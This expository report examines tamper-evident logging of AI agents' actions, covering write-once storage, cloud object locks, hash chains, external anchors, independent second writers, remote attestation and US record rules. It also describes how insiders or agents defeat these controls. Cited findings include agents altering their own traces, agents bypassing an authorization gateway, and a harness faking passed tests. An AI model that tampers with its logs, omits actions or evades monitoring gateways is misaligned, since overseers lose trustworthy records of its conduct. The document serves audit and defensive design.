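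An administrator can replace a write-once disc by copying its contents, changing an entry from 9500 to 950, burning the altered copy to a second disc and destroying the first. Sion's (2010) patent application, *Method And Apparatus for Tamper-proof Write-once-read-many Computer Storage*, lists this kind of copying among the weaknesses of optical storage. An outsider who held a hash of the original disc could detect the swap.

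Magnetic tape is physically rewritable, so write-once tape depends on the drive to prevent overwriting. According to IBM's *WORM functionality for LTO tape drives and media*, the feature needs a special cartridge and a drive whose firmware (built-in software) supports it. Sion points out that tape systems rely on everyone using approved drives. An insider could bypass the protection with a modified drive, though modifying one takes far more skill than disabling a database trigger.

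Vendors later began to sell ordinary magnetic disks with retention locks in software. *Towards Regulatory Compliance in Data Management* (2007) covers two such products. Hitachi described its lock as "virtual" write-once storage. In EMC's Centera, the application that saves a record also sets its retention period, so a harness could limit its log's protection to one day. Any lock with an end date also depends on a clock, and administrators who can set the system's clock ten years ahead can make a ten-year lock expire today.

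Hsu and colleagues objected that these products enforced the lock in large, feature-rich programs, which give an insider many places to attack. They recommended enforcing the lock in a small component, built partly in custom hardware and physically bound to the disks. Sion answers that disks fail regularly, and whoever replaces them can copy the data, alter it, and install an identical disk with the altered copy. Even a drive that blows a fuse to permanently disable writing does not prevent this, because the insider replaces the whole drive.

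### Locking an object version in Amazon S3

A cloud customer's administrators normally have no access to the disks. Amazon S3 stores files, called objects, in containers called buckets. Its Object Lock feature relies on software run by AWS, Amazon's cloud company, to block changes to objects. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains the rules.

Object Lock works only in buckets that keep versions. When someone saves a file under an existing name, S3 creates a new version and leaves the old one in place. A lock protects one version, through either a retention period, which ends on a "retain-until date", or a legal hold, which lasts until somebody removes it. A version with both stays locked until neither applies. A bucket can also have a default retention period, which S3 adds to the creation time of each new version. If the customer does not yet know when the period should begin,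 for instance because a contract is still running, an "event hold" keeps the version locked, and the period starts when someone releases the hold.

Each retention period has one of two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the version. In compliance mode, nobody can, not even the root user, who has full control of the customer's account.

Suppose the harness uploads each hour's rows to S3, and one file contains the payment of 9500 euros. The administrator has every permission in the account.

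| Administrator's attempt | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Upload an altered file under the same name | Succeeds; the original remains as an older version | Succeeds; the original remains as an older version |
| Delete the file by name | S3 reports success and adds a marker that hides the original | S3 reports success and adds a marker that hides the original |
| Permanently delete the original version | Succeeds | Fails |
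| Shorten the retention period | Succeeds | Fails |
| Remove a legal hold | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete the AWS account | Destroys the file | Destroys the file |

The first two attempts succeed in both modes because they only add something. An auditor who requests the file by name gets the newest version, which shows a payment of 950 euros, although S3 still holds the original. To find the original, she has to request all versions and compare their creation times.

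Governance mode offers little protection against an administrator who has permission to bypass the lock. Each request must also include an instruction to do so, but AWS's web console adds it by default, so clicking "delete" is enough.

In compliance mode, the weak point is the choice of retention period, because a period set for an individual file overrides the bucket's default. If the default is ten years but the harness uploads a file with a one-day period, the minimum according to AWS, the administrator can delete the file the day after. A bucket policy can impose a longer minimum, but somebody in the company writes that policy. An auditor therefore needs to check each version's retain-until date as well as the bucket's settings.

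AWS states that the only way to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to delete the account. If a company runs its whole business from one account, deleting it would be drastic and conspicuous. Storing logs in a separate account keeps most administrators away from them, but it also makes deleting the account less disruptive, since it contains nothing else.

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offer similar locks. In Azure, an administrator can change or remove a retention policy until someone locks it. After that, the retention period can only be lengthened. Google's Bucket Lock works the same way for a whole bucket. Locking the policy also prevents anyone from deleting the surrounding project until someone with the right permission lifts that block. With all three providers, outsiders rely on the provider's software, staff and clock instead of the company's,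 which is usually an improvement, as it is with a timestamp authority.

A lock protects a row only once the row reaches the locked storage, so write-once storage has an exposure window just as anchoring does.

### Hidden, replaced and filtered records

The altered S3 version illustrates a more general problem. Hsu and Ong argue in *Fossilization* (2004) that a record is useful as evidence only if an investigator can find it and receive it unaltered, and that write-once storage alone guarantees neither. They returned to the subject in a 2007 article, *WORM Storage Is Not Enough*.

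The first example is a record made up of four data blocks, numbered 1 to 4, and a list of those blocks. The blocks are on write-once storage, but the list is not. An insider writes a new block, 3′, and changes the list to 1, 2, 3′, 4. Every original block still exists, but anyone who opens the record reads a false version.

An index creates the same problem for whole records. It links a supplier's name or an amount to the place where the record is stored. If an insider deletes the index entry for a payment, a search no longer finds that payment's record. The insider can also leave the storage and the index unchanged and install a filter, in the software between the archive and the investigator, that alters records before the investigator sees them.

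Hsu and Ong's remedy, which they call fossilization, addresses each weakness separately. The system should write each record to write-once storage together with its metadata, including its list of blocks and creation date. Adding a new record to an index should never affect how anyone reaches an older one. For delivery, the operator should publish the layout of the archive so that investigators can read it with their own software. They also suggest a program that retrieves each new record as an investigator would and compares it with what the system received.

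Zhu and Hsu (2005), in *Fossilized Index*, examined how an insider can tamper with the index used to find records. The usual database index, a B-tree, rearranges its contents as new records arrive to keep searches fast. It therefore needs rewritable storage, which also lets an insider make an entry disappear. Copying the changed parts of the index to write-once storage after each addition does not solve this, because an insider can omit an entry from the next copy.

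Zhu and Hsu's generalized hash tree never moves an entry. Pei, Lau and Yu, in *TS-Trees*, describe how it works. Each node of the tree has $r$ slots, and a function of the form

$$h(x) = ((ax + b) \bmod p) \bmod r$$

assigns the record with key $x$ to one of them, where $p$ is a prime number larger than any key. If the slot is taken, the program tries a node further down, and it adds a new node when it finds no free slot.

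For example, take nodes with four slots, numbered 0 to 3, and let $p = 17$. At the top node, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. For payment 5, $3 \times 5 + 2 = 17$, which leaves 0 when divided by 17, so the payment goes into slot 0. For payment 9, $3 \times 9 + 2 = 29$, which leaves 12 when divided by 17, and 12 leaves 0 when divided by 4. Slot 0 is taken, so the program moves to a lower node, where $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. There, $4 \times 9 + 1 = 37$, which leaves 3 when divided by 17, so payment 9 goes into slot 3. A later search for payment 9 repeats the same two calculations. On write-once storage, no later payment can take either slot.

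The calculation scatters neighbouring keys, so this index can find payment 9 but cannot efficiently list every payment above 5000 euros, the sort of search an investigator runs. Pei and colleagues also warn that an insider could change the function at some level of the tree and hide the records below it, and that only a scan of the whole database would reveal the change.

Their own index keeps entries in order and can answer such questions. To keep the tree balanced, it sometimes creates blank nodes, which have no key, and fills them later. An insider can exploit these nodes to hide a record without altering any existing entry. In their example, the insider puts key 75 in a blank node above record 60, which sits on the side meant for larger keys. A search for 60 reaches 75, turns towards the smaller keys, and finds nothing. The remedy is a second, simpler tree with no blank nodes, used only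 to check the first. Sion raises a similar objection to archives that let users append text to a stored document, because an insider could add an exonerating paragraph to an incriminating letter.

The risk this poses to an agent's log depends on how the auditor reads it. In 2004 Hsu and Ong considered it impractical to scan a whole archive in the days or hours investigators allow. The log of ten million rows in the earlier example is only 5 gigabytes, so an auditor can download all of it, check the row numbers and the chain, and ignore the operator's index. If she uses the operator's search tool instead, even a Merkle tree offers limited help, because inclusion proofs do not show that the tool returned every matching row.

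### A trusted processor beside the disks

*Strong WORM* (Sion, 2008) describes a system designed to protect records from an administrator who has every password and can open the machine. It relies on a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a sealed case that destroys its secrets when it detects a physical attack. Such coprocessors are slow because the sealed case traps heat. The model in the patent application ran at 266 megahertz, compared with 3400 for the server's main processor. The coprocessor therefore handles only writes and deletions, while the main processor handles everything else and stores the data on ordinary disks.

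When a new record arrives, the secure processor assigns it the next serial number $SN$ and signs two statements,

$$S(SN,\ \text{attributes}) \quad \text{and} \quad S(SN,\ H(\text{data}))$$

where $S$ is a signature with a key that never leaves the case, and the attributes include the creation time and retention period. If the administrator swaps the disk for one with altered data, the second signature no longer matches.

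Because the serial numbers have no gaps, the server must also account for any missing record. The secure processor signs a proof of deletion for each record whose retention period has ended, and signs the lowest and highest numbers still in use. If a reader asks for record 812 and the server has neither the record nor one of these proofs, somebody has removed it improperly. The administrator might present an old signature on the highest number to hide recent records, so the secure processor signs the current highest number every few minutes, along with the time from its own clock inside the case.

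Sion defines guaranteed retention as making it impossible to alter or delete data without detection. The system does not physically prevent anyone from destroying the disks, so it is more like anchoring than like an optical disc. The evidence of tampering comes from the secure processor, which is on site, and readers have to trust its manufacturer and whoever certified its keys.

Sion reports more than 2500 transactions a second with one secure processor, and *Fighting mallory the insider* (2012), a later account of the design, gives the same figure for writes. The design reaches this speed partly by deferring work. With 1024-bit keys, the processor could make only 848 signatures a second, and each record needs two. During busy periods it could use 512-bit keys, which Sion assumed would resist an attacker for one to three hours, and sign again with longer keys when the load dropped. Both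 key lengths are too short by present standards. The main processor could also supply the hashes during busy periods, and the secure processor would check them later. Sion considered this safe because insiders rarely regret a record within minutes of creating it, but that assumption does not fit a program that plans to hide its actions.

Archives also outlast their hardware. Mitra, Winslett and colleagues (2007), in *Trustworthy Migration and Retrieval of Regulatory Compliant Records*, note that a write-once server protects a record only while it stays on that server. In Sion's design, a regulator signs a certificate naming the old and new secure processors, which authenticate each other before any protected state moves.

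Cheaper hardware is also under development. In *Socarrat for Plan 9*, Guardiola Múzquiz and Soriano-Salvador (2025) propose building tamper-evident, write-once log devices from small single-board computers. A company could place such a device beside an agent's server, but outsiders would still need a reason to trust whoever physically controlled it.

### What a lock and a hash chain add to each other

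AWS CloudTrail, a service that records requests to a customer's AWS account, shows how the two defences can work together. It delivers log files to an S3 bucket. If the customer turns on integrity validation, CloudTrail also delivers a digest file every hour, containing the SHA-256 hash of each log file from the past hour and the hash of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with a private key that the customer does not have.

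An administrator who recomputed this chain would also need AWS's signature on each new digest. Deleting one hour's digest would leave a gap in the chain. The administrator could still delete all the logs and digests, and the signatures would then be useless.

Object Lock in compliance mode prevents deletion of the log files and digests. It does not stop an administrator from uploading an altered log file under the old name. The bucket then contains two versions, and only the original matches the signed hash in the digest. The hashes still identify the original after the company moves its archive to another provider, where the old lock no longer applies. Some databases store digests of their tables in locked storage for the same reasons.

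CloudTrail records only activity that passes through AWS. If the invoice agent pays through a bank's own interface, CloudTrail does not record the payment, so the company needs its own log and chain. Kodathala suggests that operators of *aiAuthZ* copy the chain's head hash to an object-locked bucket or a transparency log. A bucket in compliance mode is a reasonable anchor even if the company owns it, because the administrator can upload 485 after 435 but cannot remove 435 or its earlier creation time. To rely on this, an outsider needs direct access to the bucket's version list, and the company must not have closed the account. Sending the outsider the hash avoids both conditions.

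### From optical discs to audit trails in US rules

The best-known legal requirement for write-once storage is Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers. In 1997 the SEC allowed these firms to keep required records electronically if the medium preserved them exclusively in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format, which at the time mainly meant optical discs. *WORM Systems Aid Compliance* (Baltazar, 2003) reported that the rule and a series of Wall Street scandals had created a large market for write-once products.

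In May 2003 the SEC clarified that firms could use any electronic storage system that met the two requirements, as Pei and colleagues recount. This allowed magnetic disks with integrated hardware and software controls that prevent overwriting during the retention period. The SEC did not accept systems that only reduced the risk of overwriting with passwords or other access controls. It also rejected systems that only stored a "fingerprint" of each record, because a fingerprint can reveal a change but does not preserve the original. By this reasoning, a hash chain could not replace write-once storage.

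The SEC added an alternative in October 2022. Firms may now use either write-once storage or a rewritable system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, and can re-create the original record. Broker-dealers had complained that they ran separate write-once archives only to satisfy the rule, while their staff worked with other systems. The SEC also wanted a rule that did not favour one technology.

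The alternative has the same problem as the audit table, because the rule specifies what the audit trail must contain but does not require a hash chain or an anchor outside the firm. An administrator who edited both a record and its history would break the rule, but an examiner might have no technical way to detect the edits.

Compliance with the older option also depends on configuration. According to AWS, the consulting firm Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under Rule 17a-4. That assessment does not show whether a particular broker-dealer chose compliance mode or a long enough retention period.

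US federal agencies follow NIST Special Publication 800-53, a broader catalogue of security controls. Its control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. This does not cover an administrator who has permission to change the log, so several optional enhancements deal with privileged users. They include storing the log on a physically separate system, protecting it cryptographically, restricting its management to a subset of privileged users, and requiring two people to approve deletions.

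Another enhancement calls for hardware-enforced write-once media. NIST distinguishes these from media with switchable write protection, such as ordinary tape cartridges. Its standard selection of controls does not include write-once hardware for any class of system, though it does include separate storage and cryptographic protection for the most sensitive ones.

### Records that a company has to delete

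Write-once storage can conflict with laws that require deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand in certain circumstances that a company erase their personal data, with exceptions that include records the company must keep by law. An agent's log can easily contain personal data, such as the name and bank account of a self-employed supplier. If the company has locked the log in compliance mode for ten years but has to erase the supplier's details after three, not even its administrator can remove them from the file.

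The simplest solution is to keep personal data in another database and record only a reference to it in the locked log. A company can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key, lock only the encrypted version, and keep the keys in ordinary storage. When it has to erase someone's data, it destroys that person's key. The locked bytes and their hashes remain, so the chain still passes verification, but nobody can read the contents unless a copy of the key survives.

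Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* uses the term "crypto-erasure" for a related method. The gateway encrypts messages, tool arguments and results under a single master key, so destroying the key would erase everyone's data. To erase selected data, the gateway clears the encrypted fields and keeps the rows. The row hashes cover digests of the content and the gateway's decisions, but not the encrypted fields, so clearing those fields leaves the chain intact. The gateway marks each affected row as redacted and records the redaction in a new chain entry.

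This method needs storage in which the gateway can clear a field, so it works in a database table but not in a file locked in compliance mode. A company could use both by keeping the encrypted contents in the database and only the rows' hashes and decisions in the locked file.

The remaining digests can still reveal personal data if the content is predictable. If a digest covers only an amount in whole euros up to 100,000 and a four-digit account number, there are about a billion combinations, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second and find the match. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the encrypted data, and erase both together. European data protection authorities said in a 2014 opinion that hashing personal data generally pseudonymises it rather than making it anonymous, so a company cannot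 assume that the digests fall outside data protection law.

An insider could also destroy evidence under the pretext of legally required erasure. In *aiAuthZ*, clearing the encrypted details of the overpayment does not break the chain, whether it is done through the gateway's redaction procedure or directly. An auditor therefore has to compare the missing fields with the redaction entries. A missing field without an entry suggests that somebody bypassed the procedure. A redaction entry shows when an erasure took place, but not that the law required it. To check that, the auditor needs the supplier's request or the retention schedule.

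## Which attacks on an AI agent's log these measures detect

So far, the company's database administrator has been the one falsifying the invoice log, but six other parties could also falsify it. Each controls a different part of the system, so a measure that works against one may be useless against another.

### Who might falsify the log

| Party | What it controls | What it normally cannot change |
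|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | The agent's host from the moment of the break-in, including any keys stored there | Copies and anchors that left the host earlier |
| The agent | Whatever its tools and credentials can reach | Systems for which it has no credentials |
| The harness | The first version of every entry | Records kept by the services it calls |
| The operator's administrator | The database, the host, its clock and the program that sends anchors | Locked files and anchors already sent |
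| The cloud account's owner | Everything in the account, including the power to close it | Copies outside the account |
| The storage provider | The stored files, the lock's software and its clock | Anchors held elsewhere |
| The anchoring service | Its own list of hashes and times | The log itself |

*Agent Flight Recorder* assumes an adversary who takes over the agent's host and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. As with Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the protection covers only entries written before the takeover.

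The company has given the agent credentials, so it does not have to break in. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, September 2026) reports that most of the agent products tested could alter their own session records. An agent also needs no motive of its own, because, as Kodathala points out, anyone who controls part of the text a model reads can steer its actions. An outsider without a password may therefore be able to use the agent's credentials.

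The harness can write a false entry, deliberately or through a bug, before the entry is hashed. The anchoring service receives only hashes, so on its own it cannot write a false entry, but it can lose, withhold or misdate an anchor. It is more dangerous if it cooperates with the operator, because together they can replace both the log and the hash that outsiders would check it against.

### Eight attacks and five ways to keep a log

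The next table assumes that the attacker is the operator's administrator, who has every password and key inside the company. The write-once storage is in compliance mode with a long retention period, and the attacker cannot close the account. The anchors include the number of entries and appear at an agreed address, and somebody outside the company compares them with the log. The last column adds a second writer to the anchored chain. A second writer is a component outside the audited party's control, such as the bank that carries out the agent's payments, that makes its own record of the same actions.

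| Attack | Plain table | Chain alone | Chain in write-once storage | Chain with external anchor | Anchored chain and second writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an old entry | Misses it | Misses it | Prevents it | Detects it | Detects it and may restore the entry |
| Cut off the tail | Misses it | Misses it | Prevents it for locked entries | Detects it up to the last anchor | Also detects missing actions after the last anchor |
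| Replace the whole chain | Misses it | Misses it | Keeps the original beside the replacement | Detects it | Detects it and may restore some entries |
| Omit an action | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the action reached the second writer |
| Record a false action | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the second writer recorded the disputed detail |
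| Delay anchoring | Has no anchors | Has no anchors | Shows late uploads | Detects it if somebody watches the schedule | Also covers some actions during the delay |
| Show a split view | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if both readers can list all versions | Detects it if both readers check the same anchors | May also show which version is true |
| Destroy the log | Loses the contents | Loses the contents | Prevents it for locked entries | Shows that a log existed | May restore some entries |

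Only write-once storage prevents changes to old entries, and it makes recovery easy because the original row is still there. A bare hash chain doesn't detect changes made by an insider who can recompute the later hashes. It does detect changes by people who can't rewrite those hashes, unless they change the last entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each entry stores the previous entry's hash but not its own, so changing the last entry in the bare chain doesn't break a link.

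An anchor detects changes to old entries but usually cannot undo them, except when the edit is small. If the administrator changed only the amount in one row, an auditor can try every possible amount until the chain again ends in the anchored hash. With hourly anchors and one 500-byte row a second, each attempt requires hashing at most 1.8 megabytes. At 500 megabytes a second, trying a million whole-euro amounts would take about an hour. The search fails if whole entries are missing, or if the row also contained a long random value that the administrator removed.

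A second writer, such as a bank, can help with rows that no anchor covers yet. The bank's statement still shows 9500 euros to account 4471 even if the administrator altered the row a minute after the payment. The statement cannot restore the name of the file that the agent read before the payment.

Locks, chains and anchors preserve whatever the harness gives them, so they don't detect actions that the harness left out or recorded falsely. A second writer can reveal these, but only if it recorded enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call without the query or the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper therefore proposes both "Action Coverage Rate", which measures whether the relevant actions appear in the record, and "Record Fidelity", which measures whether enough fields survive to reconstruct each one.

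If the 11:00 anchor is late, an outsider cannot tell whether someone used the delay to change a row or there was just an outage. Write-once storage gives a similar clue, because a file of rows from 10:00 to 11:00 with a creation time of 14:20 arrived more than three hours late. The second writer is more helpful because it records payments regardless of when the company sends its anchor.

The customer and the regulator can detect a split view if both check the same published anchors or can list every version in the same bucket. The anchors show which log the operator committed to. The readers have to compare both logs with the bank's records to learn which one is true.

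An anchor cannot restore a log that the administrator destroys, so *Agent Flight Recorder* requires a separate way to keep the entries available. Of the measures in the table, only write-once storage preserves the complete log. The bank and the supplier could together restore the records of the payment and the email.

Whether a measure detects tampering can depend on who the attacker is. An agent needs credentials for the log to alter even a plain table. With write access, it can rewrite any row not yet locked or anchored. A storage provider can bypass its own lock and alter entries, but an anchor held elsewhere would reveal the change. If the harness is the attacker, it can falsify entries as it writes them, and only the second writer protects against this.

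### Four emails at the gateway and three in the log

The two rows on omitted and false actions matter most to a company that wants to prove good conduct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines claims such as "a person approves every external email". Before an auditor can check such a claim, someone has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

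The paper's proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action but never records one it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge its records.
- If the independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.

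A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Let $R(w)$ be the records that a sound rule $f$ reads in world $w$. Suppose the claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$, but $R(w_1) = R(w_2)$. Since $f$ reads only these records, it must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

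If auditors have no independent record of the agent's actions, therefore, no sound rule can ever return "supported", because a forbidden action missing from the log would make the claim false without changing anything they read. This is the formal reason why signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints (copies of the head hash held by another party) cannot establish good conduct.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous. Without it, the auditor would have to consider more possibilities, so the log would be no stronger as evidence of good conduct. Findings against the agent would be weaker, because someone could have planted an incriminating entry.

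The proof also sets a high standard, because a sound rule must never be wrong, while auditors often accept probabilities. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a violation at one in ten, and a violation would go unrecorded one time in five. If the log shows no violation, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:45, and the chance of a violation is about 2%. If the agent can choose what to log, a violation may almost always go unrecorded, which would make a clean log weak evidence that no violation occurred.

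*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the argument with an invented case. A firm claims that every email with an attachment that its document agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by a permission a person had approved beforehand. An authorization server issues and logs these permissions, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. The agent's own log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. But it lists only three such emails, while the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account.

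The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no permission that covers the email, so if the agent sent it, the firm's claim is false. The verdict on this email is "undecidable" until another record, such as a client identifier at the gateway, identifies the sender.

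Nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint of the agent's log. If somebody had, and the log still matched it, the auditor could have ruled out a later deletion. She still could not have told whether the agent had bypassed the log, or whether a person had used its account.

The result is clearer for another email in the same case, which both the agent's log and the gateway show the agent sent on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, but the server has no record of permission for the email. This email alone contradicts the claim for all of March, provided the server's log for that period is complete. The missing permission would prove nothing if the server had lost its records for the relevant hours.

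### How independent a second writer is

The gateway in this case belongs to the firm's IT department, and the identity team exports the authorization server's log. Both groups are independent of the agent's team, which is enough for an internal auditor. But if a regulator suspects the whole firm, both are part of the audited party, so their logs are self-submitted too. The regulator would need records from outside the firm, such as those of the recipients' mail servers.

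In the invoice example, the bank has a record of the payment, and the supplier's mail server has a record of the email. The agent reads and deletes the March invoices on the company's own file server, so nobody outside the company has a record of either action.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls also write a record of the call. In the paper's protocol, Sello, the service performs or refuses the requested action, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public transparency log. It takes the owner's encryption key from the signed authorization token that the agent presents, so the agent cannot substitute another key without invalidating the token's signature.

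Figuera's receipt scheme protects an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's infrastructure. It assumes that at least one of the called services is honest, and that the adversary may control the agent, the operator's machines and the network between them, but not the services' signing keys or the owner's private key. The protection is weaker if the owner is the suspect, because only the owner can read the receipts, though a regulator who has the agent's token could still find and count them. The receipts contain only hashes of inputs and outputs, so they can confirm an amount that somebody produces but can't directly reveal a missing one.

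If the agent acts without calling a service, Sello produces no receipt, and the owner cannot tell whether it acted at all. A service that colludes with the operator can sign false receipts. The transparency log could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass verification. To rule this out, the owner can download the whole log, query several independent logs, or demand a signed statement that the results are complete. Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

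*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places the writer of a second log around the harness, so the services don't have to cooperate. One part of the writer records every request to the language model and every reply, and the other records every program the harness starts and every file it changes. The paper's tests support the approach, but the design assumes that the harness cannot write to the second log or reach the model by another route, and that the operator is honest.

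Even an accurate second writer records only what it observes. A harness could change a failed test into a passed one before sending the result to the model, and the log of model traffic would then contain the same false result as the harness's own log. Dai and colleagues catch this through the test program's exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded but does not reveal the rest of the output. The log of model traffic also lacks the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends it back to the model.

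A dishonest operator could rewrite the second log as well. The model provider may have its own copy of the model traffic, which the operator cannot change. Where no such copy exists, Dai and colleagues claim only consistency between two logs that the operator controls. There is no similar outside record of file changes on the operator's machines.

### A gateway that every action must pass

The simplest response to bypassing is to require the action to go through the second writer. If every payment has to pass through a gateway that records it, the agent cannot pay without leaving a record there. Kodathala, whose tests showed agents bypassing *aiAuthZ* through their built-in tools, offers three ways to make bypassing harder.

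The weakest measure against an agent bypassing the gateway is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger measure is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. The strongest is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which uses them only for approved calls, so an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credentials for the bank.

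This works for actions that require a credential. An agent needs no key to alter a file in its own working directory, so a separate component has to record file changes. The arrangement also fails if anyone issues the agent a second key, or if an employee pays the same supplier with a company card. The company can show an auditor that the gateway's key works, but showing that no other key exists is harder. The bank could help by confirming which keys can access the account.

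A gateway's log may also show that a call was approved without showing whether it was carried out. By default, *aiAuthZ* only approves or refuses calls, and the agent's own software carries out the approved ones. The log can therefore show that the agent had permission to pay 9500 euros, but not that it paid. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself, so it can record both the request and the response.

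The gateway's administrator can still alter its log, so that log needs its own write-once storage or published hashes. Brömme recommends several controls for the whole recording process, including separation of duties, signed event records and independent monitoring. These controls reduce the risk that one person can replace an event before its hash is published, but they do not make the gateway independent of the company.

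### Comparing the records and counting the entries

A second writer is useful only if somebody compares its record with the agent's log, and the comparison should run in both directions. In the email case, the agent logged three emails and the gateway logged four deliveries. An auditor who looks up each of the agent's entries in the gateway's log finds all three and may conclude that everything is in order. She finds the missing entry only if she also looks up each of the gateway's deliveries in the agent's log. Checking the agent's entries against the second writer's record reveals invented actions, such as a logged payment that the bank never received.

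To match entries, the auditor needs details that appear in both records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that both include a shared identifier and the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. According to the paper, an internet standards draft from September 2026 lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit records, including the requested action but not these arguments. If a log entry contains only "send payment", an auditor could match it to the wrong payment from the same day.

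Each record should also match only one record on the other side. Otherwise the agent's log could contain the same genuine payment twice, and a check only for whether the bank has such a payment would accept both entries. Dai and colleagues found this flaw in their own checks and fixed it by letting each observed item count only once.

Some differences between the records will be innocent. A bank may combine several payments into one line, or an email sent just before midnight on 31 March may arrive in April. The auditor should set the rules for such cases before seeing the records, because a company that explains each mismatch afterwards can explain away a real omission. Comparing the records will not reveal an action that both writers missed.

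Another proposal gives a witness the number of log entries along with the head hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source logging package for agents that uses such a witness to expose deletions. It warns that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service.

The witness's count covers only entries that the harness wrote. If the harness never logged the fourth email, the count sent to the witness also left it out, so the log and the count will always match. A count can expose such omissions if a second writer, such as the mail gateway, assigns the numbers. Suppose the gateway numbers the agent's emails from 1 to 4 and returns each number to the harness. A log with only numbers 1, 2 and 4 has a visible gap. If the missing email is the last one, the log has no gap, so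 the auditor also needs the latest number from the gateway.

### Proving which program ran

The operator could replace the gateway's program with a version that omits selected actions from the log. Remote attestation, which is hardware-backed proof of which code is running, is meant to expose this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that protects a program even from the machine's own operating system.

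Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to prove that an agent's reply passed through a published safety filter, and a logging gateway could use the same steps. When the protected environment loads a program $f$, it computes a hash $m$ of the program, called a measurement. The program receives an input $x$, produces a result $r$ and computes

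$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

The environment then signs a document that contains $m$ and $d$. A verifier checks the signature against a key from the platform's provider, computes $m$ from the published program, and computes $d$ from the input and result she received. If the signature is valid and both values match those in the document, the published program produced this result from this input, and nobody has changed the input or the result since.

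When Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed document, or the reply, verification failed every time. Running the system in the protected environment added 34% to response times on average, and each signed document took about a tenth of a second to generate. This delay may be acceptable for a payment but could slow an agent that makes thousands of small tool calls.

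*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves attestation of the gateway for future work. According to the paper, attestation would let a verifier check that the gateway's measurement matches a published version, instead of trusting that the operator kept recording switched on. But the measurement covers only the program inside the protected environment. If the agent can pay by another route, the log will be incomplete even though the attestation is valid. Attestation therefore works best if the bank's key exists only inside that environment.

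Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the measured program could let the agent, whose own code is not measured, run commands inside the protected environment and avoid the filter. A malicious developer can also study the published filter to learn how to get harmful replies past it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can still acquire new tools unnoticed, and that attesting single runs does not create a tamper-evident audit trail across agents.

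Verifiers also have to trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon's cloud platform to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence also depends on how well the manufacturer built the protected environment and on whether the verifier's list of approved software is current. A verifier with an outdated list might accept a version of the gateway that has a known flaw.

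Physical access is a further problem when the operator is the suspect. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments with a device placed between the processor and the memory. The attack, called TEE.fail, can also extract the keys that sign attestations. According to SC Media, neither manufacturer plans to issue a fix. An operator with such a key could run an altered gateway and sign an attestation that gives the published program's measurement. A company that keeps the gateway in its own server room has the access this attack needs. If the gateway runs in a cloud provider's data centre, the company normally has no such access, but the outsider has to trust the provider.

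## Measured cost, delay and detection in anchored logs and databases

Hashing every row and sending the results outside the company slows transactions, enlarges logs and adds fees. Researchers have measured these effects in databases, operating systems and one recorder for AI agents.

### A database with an outside notary

Snodgrass and colleagues extended MySQL in 2004 so that a protected table never loses a row. The database gives each row a hidden start time and stop time. Deleting a row only fills in its stop time, and changing a row counts as a deletion followed by an insertion, so the table serves as its own audit trail.

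Snodgrass and colleagues' system hashes each changed row while it is already in memory, produces one hash per transaction, and chains the transactions together. It then sends only the latest hash, for example every midnight, to a notary, an outside service that records the hash and the time. Sending the notary a hash of every changed row would be simpler, but they rejected this as too slow and expensive because one transaction can change thousands of rows and the notary charges for each request. But with daily notarisation, a mismatch shows only that something from that day has changed, not which row.

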